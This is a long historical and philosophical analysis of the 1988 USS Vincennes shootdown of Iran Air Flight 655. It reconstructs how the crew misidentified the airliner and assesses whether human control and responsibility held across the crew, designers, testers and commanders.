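The Vincennes was already in a fight when Flight 655 took off. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a history by the director of the Navy's historical office, US warships had been free since April to engage Iranian warships attacking neutral merchant vessels. At about 9:45 Iranian time on 3 July, Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter. The cruiser and a frigate, the Elmer Montgomery, went after them, and at 10:13 both ships opened fire. Rogers considered the boats the most immediate danger and kept his own display on them.

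Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas at 10:17, 27 minutes late. Iran's air force shared the airfield with civil airlines and had recently moved F-14s there, and US intelligence had warned of a possible attack over the 4 July weekend. Aegis detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. Following standing instructions, an operator labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy". Its transponder was sending code 6760 in Mode 3, which civil aircraft use and military aircraft can also use. The identification supervisor checked the airline timetable but ruled out Flight 655 because of the delay, according to *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems*, a 1992 master's thesis by Dotterway, a US Air Force captain.

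At about 10:20 the identification supervisor saw a different reply on a separate IFF box, code 1100 in Mode 2. Only military aircraft use Mode 2. US intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14s, and he announced a possible F-14. Another operator put "F-14" on the large screen, and the adviser reported an approaching F-14 to Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded US forces in the Gulf. In the same minute a shell jammed in one of the ship's two main guns. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to bring the other gun to bear, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

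A minute later the adviser told Less that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. Less agreed but told him to warn the aircraft first. One officer noticed that the aircraft was slowly climbing, jumped up and called out "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial airliner. Rogers raised his hand to show he had heard.

At 20 miles Rogers held his fire, mainly because the ship had detected no radar signals from the aircraft. An attacking fighter might be using its radar, although an F-14 could also fly with it off. Shortly after the aircraft passed 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed on the air picture, began reporting that it was descending. He repeated the warning in every gap on the circuit and ended up shouting. The adviser told Rogers that the aircraft had left its route and was diving towards the ship at increasing speed.

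Rogers gave the order to fire at 10:24, when the aircraft was about ten miles away. Two missiles hit it at eight miles and 13,500 feet. It was still climbing towards its assigned 14,000 feet and was inside its 20-mile-wide airway, about three miles from the centre line. Rogers had known of a possible threat for three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire.

### A genuine code from another aircraft

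The tapes show only the civil code 6760 from Flight 655, and Airbus had never delivered an aircraft with Mode 2 equipment. Fogarty traced the false Mode 2 reply to the design of the IFF box, which accepted replies from a set distance that did not change as the selected aircraft moved. The identification supervisor selected the airliner near the airfield and left it selected for almost 90 seconds. As the airliner moved out over the sea, the box kept accepting replies from Bandar Abbas, where a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the Mode 2 reply. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far along the surface.

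The code was therefore probably genuine but belonged to another aircraft. The tactical information coordinator queried the airliner again after the announcement and got only a Mode 3 reply, but nobody removed the F-14 label. That reply did not prove that the aircraft was civil, however, since Iranian military aircraft sometimes used Mode 3 and followed civil air routes.

The unanswered radio warnings seemed to confirm the threat. The Vincennes and the frigate USS Sides sent nine warnings, five on a military distress frequency and four on the international one. Several on the military frequency addressed an "Iranian fighter" or "Iranian F-14". Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot, Captain Rezaian, was probably too busy with the climb and two air traffic control centres to be listening to the distress frequency.

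Even if the pilot was listening, he may not have known that the warnings were for him. The Navy later told the International Civil Aviation Organization that only one transmission was clearly meant for his aircraft, according to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study*. The Sides sent it about 40 seconds before the launch and included the aircraft's transponder code. Most of the other warnings identified the aircraft by its course and speed, and several added a bearing to a ship that the pilot could not see on any instrument. Only one gave the aircraft's latitude and longitude.

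Silence was therefore weak evidence of who was in the aircraft. An attacker would probably not answer, but neither would an airliner whose crew had not heard the call or had not realised it was meant for them. Patriot's software relied on the same weak inference when IFF queries went unanswered, but on the Vincennes people made it.

### What Aegis recorded and what the crew remembered

The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily from take-off until the missiles hit. Its transponder also reported a rising altitude, and the radar on the Sides showed the same climb. The crew's memories agree fairly well with the tapes at first and then diverge.

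| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude on the Aegis tapes (feet) | Altitudes the crew later recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| About 30 | 7,000 | 8,000 to 9,000 |
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,800; 7,700 |
| 10 (launch) | 12,950 | 10,000; 7,800 |
| 8 (impact) | 13,500 | 7,000 |

The ship's own radio warnings are better evidence of what operators could read at the time. They gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000 feet at 10:19, 7,000 feet at 10:21, and 9,000 and then 10,000 feet at 10:22, which all match the tapes. But a listener had to remember each number and compare it with the next to notice the climb.

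The later memories are less reliable because the crew had seen other numbers by then. One supervisor remembered 7,800 feet at six miles, which Fogarty matched to the wreckage's altitude 33 seconds after the impact. The ship's written report that evening also gave 7,800 feet, descending, at 445 knots. The 7,800-foot figure had been circulating on the ship by the time investigators began their interviews three days later, so the people who remembered it can't be counted as independent sources.

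The public also heard the mistaken version first. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, initially described an aircraft diving between 7,000 and 9,000 feet, outside its normal air corridor, at more than 500 miles an hour. Fogarty found that it had been climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed.

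### Seeing the attack they expected

Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain the gap between the tapes and the testimony. They suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which people convinced of a story unconsciously distort new information to fit it. The tactical information coordinator believed an F-14 was attacking. He also thought the junior officer in charge of the air-defence consoles was inexperienced and weak, so he took on a leading role, and others accepted his reports.

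The crew had reasons to expect an attack. In the month before the shootdown, US ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military aircraft and only two were airliners. A crew would have learned from this record that an aircraft worth challenging was hardly ever an airliner. The record was a misleading guide to overall air traffic, however, because ships did not challenge the many airliners they recognised. Air traffic control in Oman handled at least 1,775 commercial flights in a single week that July.

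The psychologist Richard Nisbett made a similar diagnosis to Congress, attributing "expectancy bias" to the captain as well as the crew, according to The Lockerbie Case's blog post *The psychology of USS Vincennes incident* (2014). Expectation also helps to explain how Rogers read the ambiguous evidence. He thought the aircraft was flying lower than airliners usually did, but an airliner is always low a few minutes after take-off. Its speed of about 380 knots was slightly above an Airbus's normal climb speed and within the range at which Iranian F-14s patrolled.

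Scenario fulfilment has difficulty explaining the timing of the error. The F-14 report came at about 10:20, yet the coordinator remembered the correct altitude, 11,000 feet, when the aircraft was 15 miles away about three minutes later. If his belief in an attack was enough to distort the numbers, it should have distorted them sooner. Increasing stress may account for the delay, but the theory doesn't explain why the error took the form it did.

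It more convincingly explains why nobody corrected him. The adviser could have checked the altitude on the panel in front of him, but he testified that data "doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he had worked with and considered reliable.

### Miles read as thousands of feet

Fogarty's simpler explanation was that the coordinator may have called out only the distance, which listeners took for altitude, or may have confused the two numbers on his panel. Between 15 and 10 miles the distance was falling while the altitude was rising, so either mistake would make a climb look like a dive.

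The testimony fits this explanation surprisingly well. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, noted that the coordinator had reported a descent of 1,000 feet per mile. Reading a distance in miles as an altitude in thousands of feet gives exactly that rate, whatever the aircraft is doing. The coordinator also remembered that the altitude stayed the same between 15 and 11 miles, which puts it at 11,000 feet at 11 miles, and that it was 10,000 feet at ten miles.

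Misreading distance as altitude can't be the whole explanation. Another operator remembered reporting on a different circuit that the aircraft was descending when it was 20 to 25 miles away. Misreading a distance of 20 miles would have given an altitude of 20,000 feet, which nobody reported. But the only evidence for that earlier report is the operator's memory, and Fogarty found that the altitudes passed to Rogers on the main circuit were correct until the aircraft was about 15 miles away.

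### The number 4474

Dotterway, whose thesis drew on interviews with Rogers, argued that the crew had seen accurate data about a second aircraft. American and allied ships shared their radar tracks over a data link, and each ship numbered new radar tracks from its own block. The Vincennes numbered Flight 655 as 4474, while the Sides numbered it 4131. Aegis matched the two entries as one aircraft, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse. It did not alert the operators to the change.

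According to Rogers, another American ship then happened to give the number 4474 to an A-6, a US Navy attack aircraft descending over the Gulf of Oman. He said a British warship relayed that radar track to the Vincennes. When Flight 655 was 20 miles away, Rogers asked what 4474 was doing. An operator typed in the number and answered that the aircraft was at 12,000 feet and descending at 459 knots.

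The tapes confirm part of this account. During the minute that began at 10:22, somebody at one console called up number 4474 for five seconds. It belonged to an aircraft 110 miles to the south-east, flying at 11,900 feet and 448 knots. This is strong evidence that the number had been reused and that at least one person on the Vincennes looked at the wrong aircraft. That mistake would also explain why two operators remembered Flight 655 flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the tapes never show it above 385.

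Fogarty's report rejected the idea that radar tracks had been mixed up, on the grounds that no second aircraft had carried track number 4131 at the time. That finding doesn't address Dotterway's account, in which a second aircraft carried the number 4474.

Her statistics are less persuasive than the tape entry. She collected 18 altitudes that the crew remembered, removed seven that matched the tapes and two that seemed out of place, and found that the remaining nine fell steadily with time, with a correlation of −0.84. But the tapes showed the aircraft climbing, so removing the memories that matched them was bound to make the rest look more like a descent. The result also depends heavily on one operator's memory of 12,000 feet at 10:22, without which the correlation is only −0.46.

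The A-6 also cannot explain the most important reports. Its radar track disappeared from the system 40 seconds after the operator looked it up, and most of the low altitudes were reported in the final minute. The coordinator, whose warnings reached Rogers through the adviser, said he noticed the track number change to 4131 when the aircraft was still more than 30 miles away.

The three explanations work best together. A glance at the A-6 may have started the talk of a fast, descending aircraft. The coordinator's confusion of distance and altitude probably kept it going, and expecting an attack made the crew less likely to check. The confusion of distance and altitude is the best-supported explanation for the reports Rogers heard just before he fired.

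### Whether the ship followed the facts

This analysis applies the tracking condition to Fogarty's findings, though his investigation did not use it. Aegis's altitude readings satisfied both of Nozick's conditionals, since they showed a climb when the aircraft climbed and would have shown a descent if it had descended. The IFF box did worse because it could attach one aircraft's code to another's symbol, but the main system kept the correct code throughout.

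The socio-technical system as a whole, including the displays, headphone circuits, adviser and captain, had to determine whether the approaching aircraft was attacking, and it mistook an airliner for an attacker. So it violated the first conditional at least once. It would probably have satisfied the second, since a crew so ready to see an attack would have been unlikely to miss a real one.

The obvious objection, summed up in the title of Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, is that Aegis worked, some sailors misread it, and such ordinary human error does not show that the system was out of control. Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which underlies the tracking condition, gives this objection some weight because its moderate standard allows for occasional lapses.

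The answer depends on whether the ship would have fired without the lapse, and Fogarty's two superiors disagreed about this. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal, while Crowe thought this unlikely. Crowe also argued that the crew would probably have acted the same way if the aircraft had not been labelled an F-14, because it came from a military airfield, flew straight at the ship during a battle and did not respond.

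Crowe meant this as a defence of Rogers, but it is the stronger evidence against the system. If he was right, the Vincennes would have fired on any airliner that took off towards it during the gunfight and did not answer its warnings, even if the crew had read every instrument correctly. Flight 655 flew that route twice a week. A system that would shoot down any such airliner fails the first conditional because of its policy, and the crew's misreadings make little difference to that failure.

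If Crist was right, the shootdown looks more like an accident, because the crew would have held fire on a climbing aircraft. But the mistake went uncorrected even though several people had the information to correct it. The coordinator's second IFF query produced no military code. An officer noticed the climb and said the aircraft might be an airliner. The warnings contained the correct altitudes, and the adviser had the correct altitude on the panel in front of him.

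The process could continue without anyone checking an alarming report against the instruments, and the organisation of the room made such a check less likely. Rogers had moved the main air-defence role from the usual officer to the adviser, which left the usual officer working largely as a console operator and the adviser doing two jobs. So many people were using the main headphone circuit that they had trouble getting messages across.

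One could also defend the ship by arguing that it was tracking its commanders' decision to put its safety first when in doubt. After the attack on the Stark, American commanders had warned airlines that aircraft that did not answer might be at risk, so they had at least considered the danger to civil aircraft, which the commanders in the Tornado case apparently had not done. But they had also told arriving ships to use the international distress frequency to contact airliners, and Less insisted on a warning before the ship fired. Their preference for the ship's safety in doubtful cases did not extend to leaving correct information about an airliner unused on a console.

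The captain of the Sides judged the same aircraft harmless. He considered its path past his ship, the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, the lack of radar signals and his experience of earlier flights. One of his operators had recognised it as a regular airliner. So a crew could reach the right answer from similar data, but the Sides was not on the aircraft's course or in a gunfight. As with the two Patriot batteries on 2 April 2003, the crew that felt less threatened judged better. Rogers later told Dotterway that the Sides had not passed its assessment to the Vincennes.

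### What a better display would have changed

Imagining a better display helps test whether the failure lay in the crew or in the system around them. If the large screen had shown Flight 655's altitude with an arrow pointing up, the reports of a dive would have contradicted what the captain, the adviser and everyone near them could see.

Rogers would probably have paid attention to an arrow on the display, since he had already held fire at 20 miles because the evidence was incomplete. Fogarty also thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. But the F-14 label and the unanswered warnings would have remained, and Crowe pointed out that an aircraft at 13,000 feet and nine miles could still attack. Rogers was also concentrating on the gunboats. The arrow would almost certainly have undermined the false report, and it would have improved Flight 655's chances,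 but Rogers might still have fired.

Changing the map would have helped less. The adviser's screen showed the airway as a single line, and Rogers believed that airliners normally kept to the centre. If the screen had shown the airway's full 20-mile width, the aircraft would have appeared well inside it, but an attacker could use an airway as cover.

The most useful change would have been an IFF box whose setting followed the selected aircraft. It would probably have prevented the F-14 report about four minutes before the launch, while the altitude arrow could have corrected only the reports made in the last 20 or 30 seconds. Crowe's view that the label made no difference is hard to reconcile with the psychological findings that the Mode 2 report convinced the coordinator he was watching an F-14. Without that report, the officer who suggested an airliner would have been contradicting a provisional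 label instead of an F-14 identification.

The Vincennes crew made ordinary individual mistakes, such as misreading a number, trusting a colleague or using an out-of-date reference. These mistakes amount to a failure of tracking because fairly small changes to the equipment would probably have prevented or exposed them, and because the procedures did not reliably bring correct information into the decision. The case would be different if the captain had misread an altitude that was plainly in front of him and that a rule required him to check.

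This verdict applies to reasons as well as facts. The 290 people aboard the airliner were an overwhelming reason to hold fire. Rogers did not know about them, so his motivating reason, to protect his ship, favoured firing. As in the Tornado case, the weapon carried out its commander's decision perfectly but failed to respond to the normative reason against firing.

### Why Patriot failed differently

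The Vincennes crew mislabelled the aircraft even though the ship's computer held evidence against the label, including the aircraft's altitude. A delay would have helped only if someone had used the time to look at that evidence. In the Tornado case, the Patriot software attached the wrong label, and the crew had no information with which to correct it.

The two crews also made opposite mistakes about what to trust. Patriot's operators had learned to believe the software, while the adviser on the Vincennes believed his colleagues over the panel in front of him. Telling crews to rely on the computer would have been good advice on the Vincennes but was bad advice for Patriot. A rule that suited both would have required a second source, independent of the first, before firing.

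Bode and Watts's judgement that human control was meaningless fits the Tornado shootdown better than that of Flight 655. Rogers could refuse to fire, and he did so at 20 miles. His control failed in the next minute and a half, when the information he needed to decide well was on other people's panels.

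## Who could answer for the Vincennes and its combat system

Captain Rogers commanded the Vincennes and gave the order to fire, but that alone does not satisfy the tracing condition. The person who answers for the system must also be in a position to understand how it might kill the wrong people. The candidates are Rogers, his superiors, and the people who designed, bought and tested Aegis. Fogarty's investigation did not use the tracing condition, so this section reaches its verdict by applying the condition to the public record.

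### The chase into Iranian waters

US warships were in the Gulf because Iran and Iraq, at war since 1980, were attacking merchant ships. Dotterway puts the total at 248 ships between March 1984 and June 1987. In the spring of 1987 the United States committed to protecting eleven Kuwaiti tankers, which it put under the American flag.

The Vincennes worried other captains from its first patrol. On 2 June 1988 an Iranian frigate stopped a cargo ship to search it for war material, as international law allowed. Rogers brought the Vincennes in close and ordered the frigate USS Sides to fall in behind the Iranian warship. Robert Hattan, captain of the Sides, protested by radio that this would inflame the situation. Headquarters in Bahrain agreed and told the Vincennes to back off. David Evans, who interviewed the officers involved for his 1993 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, writes that Rogers's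 memoir moved the incident to 14 June and presented Rogers as the cautious one. Rogers later accepted the earlier date.

On the morning of 3 July, according to Cox, Rogers took his ship 50 miles off its assigned station as a precaution, and the commander of the destroyer squadron countermanded the move. The ship's helicopter stayed to watch the Iranian gunboats, one of which fired about ten rounds ahead of the helicopter. The pilot admitted under oath that he had flown within two to three miles of the boats, although his orders were to stay at least four miles away. Rogers turned back towards the gunboats. Evans reconstructed what followed from the investigation, the ship's data and a Navy video shot on the bridge.

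| Iranian time | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9:46 | The chase begins, with the boats at least seven nautical miles away |
| 10:09 | Rogers asks permission to fire, reporting that the boats are closing on his ships |
| About 10:10 | The Vincennes and the Elmer Montgomery enter Iranian territorial waters |
| 10:11 | Rogers receives permission |
| 10:12 | The boats turn towards the Vincennes |
| 10:13 | The Vincennes opens fire |
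| 10:17 | Flight 655 takes off |

The boats turned a minute after Rogers received permission to shoot at them. Admiral Crowe's review, printed with the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), listed their turn among the hostile acts that led the ships to engage. In 1992, Crowe told Congress when the boats had turned. The video also shows the cruiser racing past one boat lying still and another whose crew were relaxing on deck.

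In 1992 Newsweek's "Sea of Lies", by John Barry and Roger Charles, accused the Navy of a cover-up. Crowe angrily denied it. Time's *Sailing The Sea of Lies* reported that he had already refuted one of Newsweek's main claims, that US forces had secretly seized several Iranian vessels. But the unclassified investigation report had left out the Vincennes's crossing into Iranian waters, and Crowe conceded to Congress that the Aegis tapes showed it.

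David Carlson, who had taken over the Sides from Hattan, was the Navy's most outspoken critic of the Vincennes, which his crew called "Robocruiser". In a 1989 article, reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Too Aggressive in Downing Jet, Officer Writes*, he guessed that the Vincennes' crew wanted to prove what Aegis could do. Carlson had a reason to direct attention away from his own ship, which had the evidence that the aircraft was an airliner. But he admitted that he should have pressed for another look at the aircraft's IFF signals, which makes him more believable.

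### What Rogers said in his defence

Rogers told Evans that he had gone north to bring the helicopter back under the protection of his air-defence missiles. Evans replied that the helicopter was about 19 miles away, already within the missiles' range, and could fly at three times the ship's speed. Rogers gave Navy Times a better reason, saying that he lost radio contact with the helicopter beyond 15 miles. But the ship could have closed that four-mile gap in about eight minutes at 30 knots, and the chase lasted almost half an hour.

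He also maintained that he had never entered Iranian waters, which the tapes contradict. When the ship came home, he told reporters that he and his crew were "devastated" but that Iran bore most of the blame, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vincennes Crew Gets Upbeat Welcome Home*.

Crowe made a stronger case for him. The Elmer Montgomery had seen 13 gunboats challenging merchant ships that morning, and any of them might have been on a suicide mission. Crowe also wrote that the Vincennes had orders to support the frigate. That claim is hard to reconcile with Cox's account of the countermanded move, and Evans says the investigation's evidence contradicts it. Rogers had good reason to watch the boats, but the evidence that he had to chase them is weak.

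### The rules after the Stark and the choice of ship

Before an Iraqi aircraft hit the Stark in May 1987, an American radar plane had told the frigate about it. Commanders concluded that waiting could be fatal, and under the revised rules of engagement captains had an unambiguous duty to protect their ships. *Machine Failing* notes that the political scientist Scott Sagan called these "hair trigger" rules a permissive cause of the shootdown, meaning they allowed it without making it happen. That seems right, since under these rules Rogers held his fire at 20 miles and Carlson judged the same aircraft harmless.

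In September 1987 the United States reissued a notice warning airlines of the danger to aircraft that did not answer. This is the most revealing document for tracing, because it shows that the commanders had foreseen, ten months in advance, almost exactly what happened to Flight 655. The public record contains no such document for Patriot from before the Tornado was lost.

The notice can also count against the commanders. Crowe complained that few airlines had rerouted their flights, as if the warning had made the airlines responsible. An airline that keeps flying through a dangerous area does take on some responsibility, but the commanders still knew that a captain following their rules might kill people who had never heard of the notice.

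The choice to send an Aegis cruiser is easier to defend. Iran could launch Silkworm anti-ship missiles from land at a few minutes' notice, and they took only seconds to arrive. Crowe considered Aegis the best defence against them. He admitted that operating near an airfield could take away much of the advantage of its long-range radar, but he blamed geography for that. Evans objected mainly that Rogers then took a ship sent to stop missiles into coastal waters to fight small boats, and that his superiors let him.

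Those superiors had reason to be careful with Rogers. They had restrained him on 2 June, and the squadron commander had done so again that morning. Evans also quotes a letter from a man who had helped run war games at a Navy training course and remembered Rogers breaking the rules of engagement in them. The letter was written a year after the shootdown, so it is weaker evidence than the two orders. Admiral Less, who approved both the attack on the boats and the conditional plan to shoot at the aircraft, had no data link to show him what the ships could see, so he had to rely on radio reports from Rogers's ship.

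### Whether responsibility goes back to the chase

A drunk driver is responsible for a crash because he chose to drink when he was sober and knew the danger. If Rogers's position is similar, his responsibility does not depend on what he could have worked out in the last four minutes.

The chase made those minutes harder. Crowe's list of six problems that Rogers "could not control or discount" included the battle with the boats and the shortage of time, but both came partly from Rogers's own decision to go north. Half an hour at 30 knots covers 15 nautical miles, and the airliner was flying at about six miles a minute. If Rogers had stayed where he was, he might have had up to two and a half minutes more than the three minutes and 40 seconds he had. He would also not have been in a gunfight, and the approaching aircraft would not have looked like part of one.

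He could also have foreseen the general danger. His crew kept an airline timetable in the combat information center, he knew from experience how airliners used the route, and he knew that fighters shared the airfield.

But any captain who enters a battle loses some of his ability to attend to other things. If that alone made him responsible for every later mistake, every commander who fought would be to blame for the confusion that followed. The comparison with drinking therefore works only if the fight was unnecessary. Evans's timeline suggests it was unnecessary, because the boats appeared to be heading home. Crowe's account suggests that Rogers was protecting shipping, but the recorded times fit Evans's version better.

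The comparison is weaker on the question of knowledge. Every driver knows that alcohol impairs driving, but Rogers had much less reason to know how poorly his ship's displays would serve a captain who was busy with something else. General Crist similarly wrote that previous drills gave Rogers no reason to expect the reorganised air-defence team to fail under stress. Rogers probably bears some responsibility for putting his ship in that position, but he didn't create all of its weaknesses, some of which dated back to the 1970s.

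### The altitude indicator that RCA turned down

The electronics company RCA won the main contract for Aegis in 1969. Matt Jaffe, a systems engineer there in the mid-1970s, had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of the same kind. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. Without this rate, operators had to remember or write down altitude readings taken at different times and subtract them during combat. In a 2023 interview for *Machine Failing*, Jaffe recalled screaming at his boss that if RCA would not listen to his experience, it should fire him.

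His managers refused, saying that the display had little room, more numbers might overload the operators, and the width of the radar's beam could make the rate unreliable. His supervisor added that the Navy had never asked for it.

The objection about the beam is serious, because a radar works out altitude from the angle at which it sees an aircraft. If, for illustration, that angle could be wrong by up to a tenth of a degree, the calculated altitude at 20 nautical miles could be wrong by about 210 feet. If the computer compared two readings taken four seconds apart, the errors could add up to a false climb or dive of more than 6,000 feet a minute. If it compared readings a minute apart, they could add up to only about 420 feet, while Flight 655 was climbing at roughly 2,000 feet a minute, so the arrow would have pointed up. It would also have been slower to show a real dive, which matters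 a great deal when an attacker may be a minute away. The objection was therefore a good reason to design the indicator carefully, but not to leave it out.

The argument about clutter also has some force, since an arrow beside every aircraft would add to a crowded screen, but the indicator could have appeared only for an aircraft an operator had selected. In August 1988 Crowe recommended that the Navy look into showing "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens. He and the defense secretary had visited a mock-up of the ship's consoles, and even to their "inexperienced eyes" the captain seemed to need a way to pick out the crucial information. The fault was much easier to see by then because they knew which piece of information had been missing.

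The supervisor's last reason matters most for tracing. According to Jaffe, RCA wrote a specification of what the software should do and sent it to the Navy, whose officers came back for a single meeting of a few hours. The officers on the project team were senior but had not operated such systems. RCA thus treated the Navy's silence as a decision, although the Navy had had little chance to find out what its operators would need.

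This story rests solely on Jaffe's memory of an argument almost 50 years earlier, and a famous accident later seemed to prove him right. He did acknowledge that some of his managers' objections were valid, which would be less likely if he were inventing a grievance.

Nobody is known to have made a similar argument about the other faults. Aegis could reuse an aircraft's old track number without alerting anyone, and the IFF box could show a reply from a different place. The first fault resembles what programmers call a dangling pointer, a label that still works after the thing it referred to has moved. Patrick Hew, a researcher at Australia's Department of Defence, points out that the dangers of dangling pointers are well known. Nancy Roberts, who supervised Dotterway's thesis, told *Machine Failing* that the risks of reassigning numbers were well established. Aegis's designers could therefore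 have foreseen this problem, though there is no evidence that they did.

### Tests in which the crew knew what was coming

The General Accounting Office examined the Navy's testing of Aegis as part of a wider review, *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988). The report came out three weeks after the shootdown, but the auditors had finished their fieldwork in March, so the shootdown did not influence their findings. They assessed the version of Aegis meant for a new class of destroyer, and much of their evidence came from sea trials of the first Aegis cruiser, the Ticonderoga. They did not examine the Vincennes or its crew.

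In the Ticonderoga's trials, the crew could roughly predict when and from where an attack would come, and what kind it would be. Aircraft laid clouds of radar-reflecting strips and left the area before each jamming test. Under safety rules, target drones could approach only from a predictable direction. Notices gave the time of a test to within six to eight hours and named the aircraft that would launch the drones. One of the Navy's testers said it took no "mental magician" to know where the drones would come from. Other trials took place at RCA's site in Moorestown, New Jersey, on land and without live missiles.

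The auditors found no trial in which the crew's intelligence reports were missing or wrong. On 3 July, intelligence about a possible Iranian attack made the crew more likely to misidentify an airliner.

The trials also could not have shown whether a crew would correctly hold fire. The auditors noted that the targets in the Aegis trials were the threats, so the crew was meant to shoot down every one that approached. Like the wolf photographs taken in snow, such tests can produce excellent scores without showing how a crew would treat an approaching aircraft that was not a threat.

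The Navy's testers answered that warning the crew was irrelevant because Aegis could work fully automatically. That is reasonable if the test is whether the missiles can hit a drone. But the Navy relied on people to decide what an aircraft was, and the answer shows that the testers were not treating the crew's judgement as part of what they had to test. Newsweek suggested that the Navy feared Congress would stop paying for Aegis if it did badly. That fear would explain the easy trials, but ordinary safety limits explain many of them too.

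Richard Pew, speaking to Congress for the American Psychological Association, said that designers decide how much to automate while defining a system's basic structure. That choice is difficult to change by the time a crew takes the system to sea. Realistic tests before then might have exposed the lack of an altitude display, because a crew that had to tell climbing airliners from diving fighters would soon have noticed it.

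### Why being in command is not enough

Rogers knew that, as captain, he was accountable for his ship. He therefore met the second part of the tracing condition, but this doesn't show that he met the first, which requires understanding what the system can do. If a formal appointment were enough, every weapon with a commander would meet the condition, including the one in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, whose commanders accept responsibility but overestimate its capabilities.

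Crowe defended Rogers by writing that nobody can double-check every report in battle and that a captain must rely on his subordinates. This is a fair defence, but it also means that a captain is accountable for much that he cannot know. Whether Rogers meets the tracing condition depends on whether he knew enough about how those reports could be wrong.

Rogers must have known that the large screens did not show altitude, because he used them every day and relied on people to read the numbers out. He apparently did not know that Aegis could replace an aircraft's track number, since by his own account he asked what 4474 was doing after the system had dropped it. There is no sign that he knew how the IFF box could attach a distant aircraft's reply to the wrong symbol. One of his tactical officers may have known even less, since a colleague told Newsweek that the officer was uncomfortable with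 computers and stuck notes on his screen.

The published analysis closest to a tracing verdict is Hew's *Preserving a combat commander's moral agency*. He argues that a commander can be praised or blamed only if he handles information by its meaning and can check that the symbols in front of him are true. He takes the first requirement from John Searle's thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding the language. Hew thinks somebody on the Vincennes treated "4474" in this way, typing in the number when the captain wanted to know about the approaching aircraft.

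Hew's second requirement draws on Aristotle, who noted that penalties were doubled for people who did wrong while drunk, because they could have stayed sober. Likewise, a commander who can check his sensors and chooses not to is responsible for his ignorance. On the Vincennes, Rogers and his adviser could have read the aircraft's altitude on the panels in front of them, so they were partly responsible for not knowing it, although the battle and the poor display excuse a good deal. The false military code was different, because nothing on Rogers's screens could have shown him that it came from another aircraft.

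Hew suggests that when a system's design takes away a commander's ability to judge, responsibility might pass to the people who designed, approved or built it. But he knows of no established way to divide it among them. So his argument can show that Rogers was not fully responsible for believing the code without showing that anyone else was.

### Who understood, and who would answer

The right-hand column is again mostly inferred from people's duties.

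| Role | Did they understand the limits? | Did they see that they would have to answer for the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers at RCA | Jaffe did, about altitude. Others could have foreseen the reused numbers | Jaffe took it personally, but he could not make the decision |
| RCA's managers | Partly. They had heard the case for the indicator and rejected it | Doubtful. They treated it as something for the Navy to request |
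| The Navy's project officers | Probably not. They had little time or relevant experience | For the programme, but probably not for a detail of the display |
| The Navy's testers | They knew that crews had warning of attacks, but thought it irrelevant | Little sign of it |
| Commanders in the Gulf | They knew that airliners were at risk and that Rogers was aggressive, but could not see the ship's data | Yes |
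| Captain Rogers | Partly. He knew the general danger and the lack of altitude on the large screens, but apparently not the other faults | Yes |
| The air-defence adviser and operators | They could read the panels, but probably did not know about the IFF box's error | Yes, for their own reports |
| Captain Carlson of the Sides | He judged the aircraft correctly, but assumed that an Aegis cruiser knew more | Apparently only afterwards, when he accepted a share of the blame |

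The situation of RCA and the Navy comes close to the responsibility gap described in the 2018 paper. Jaffe's managers at RCA knew about a weakness but left it to the Navy to ask for a remedy, and the Navy, which was accountable for the ship, did not know enough to ask for one. Knowledge and responsibility were split in much the same way between Patriot's developers and crews before the Tornado was lost.

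For Patriot, however, the crews and apparently their commanders did not know that the software could mistake an aircraft for a missile. On the Vincennes, the corresponding error was shooting at an airliner that did not answer, and the commanders had described that danger in writing. Rogers also understood the danger. He knew that Aegis did not identify aircraft for him, that people under pressure did this, and that airliners used the airfield.

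Rogers also had the power to prevent the mistake and at least some motive to use it. He held fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away because the evidence was incomplete. That makes him a better candidate to answer for the shootdown than anyone in the Tornado case, even on the strict reading of the tracing condition. The best argument against holding him responsible is that he overestimated how good his information was. But he did not need to know how the IFF box worked to understand that his crew might be wrong about an aircraft, and he could have asked for its altitude again.

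The Vincennes therefore probably met the tracing condition, though not by a wide margin, and the case for a responsibility gap is considerably weaker than for Patriot. The remaining gap concerns particular faults, above all the IFF box, for which no one person is known to have had both the knowledge and the responsibility. This verdict does not depend on whether Rogers was right to chase the gunboats. He is more to blame if the chase was reckless, but the condition requires only that somebody understood the danger and could answer for it.

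## Official blame compared with the verdict of the two conditions

The Pentagon cleared Rogers and everyone else on the Vincennes within seven weeks of the shootdown of Flight 655. The American inquiries into the Patriot shootdowns took more than a year each and, as far as the public record shows, also ended without punishment. Under the two conditions, Rogers is more to blame than the Navy found, and the Patriot tactical director is less to blame than the Army's own board found.

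### How the Navy cleared its crew

Fogarty signed his report on 28 July 1988. In the version the US Department of Defense published, he found no negligent or culpable conduct by any US Navy personnel and recommended no disciplinary or administrative action. He thought Iran shared the responsibility, because it had let an airliner fly a fairly low route close to fighting that had gone on for hours.

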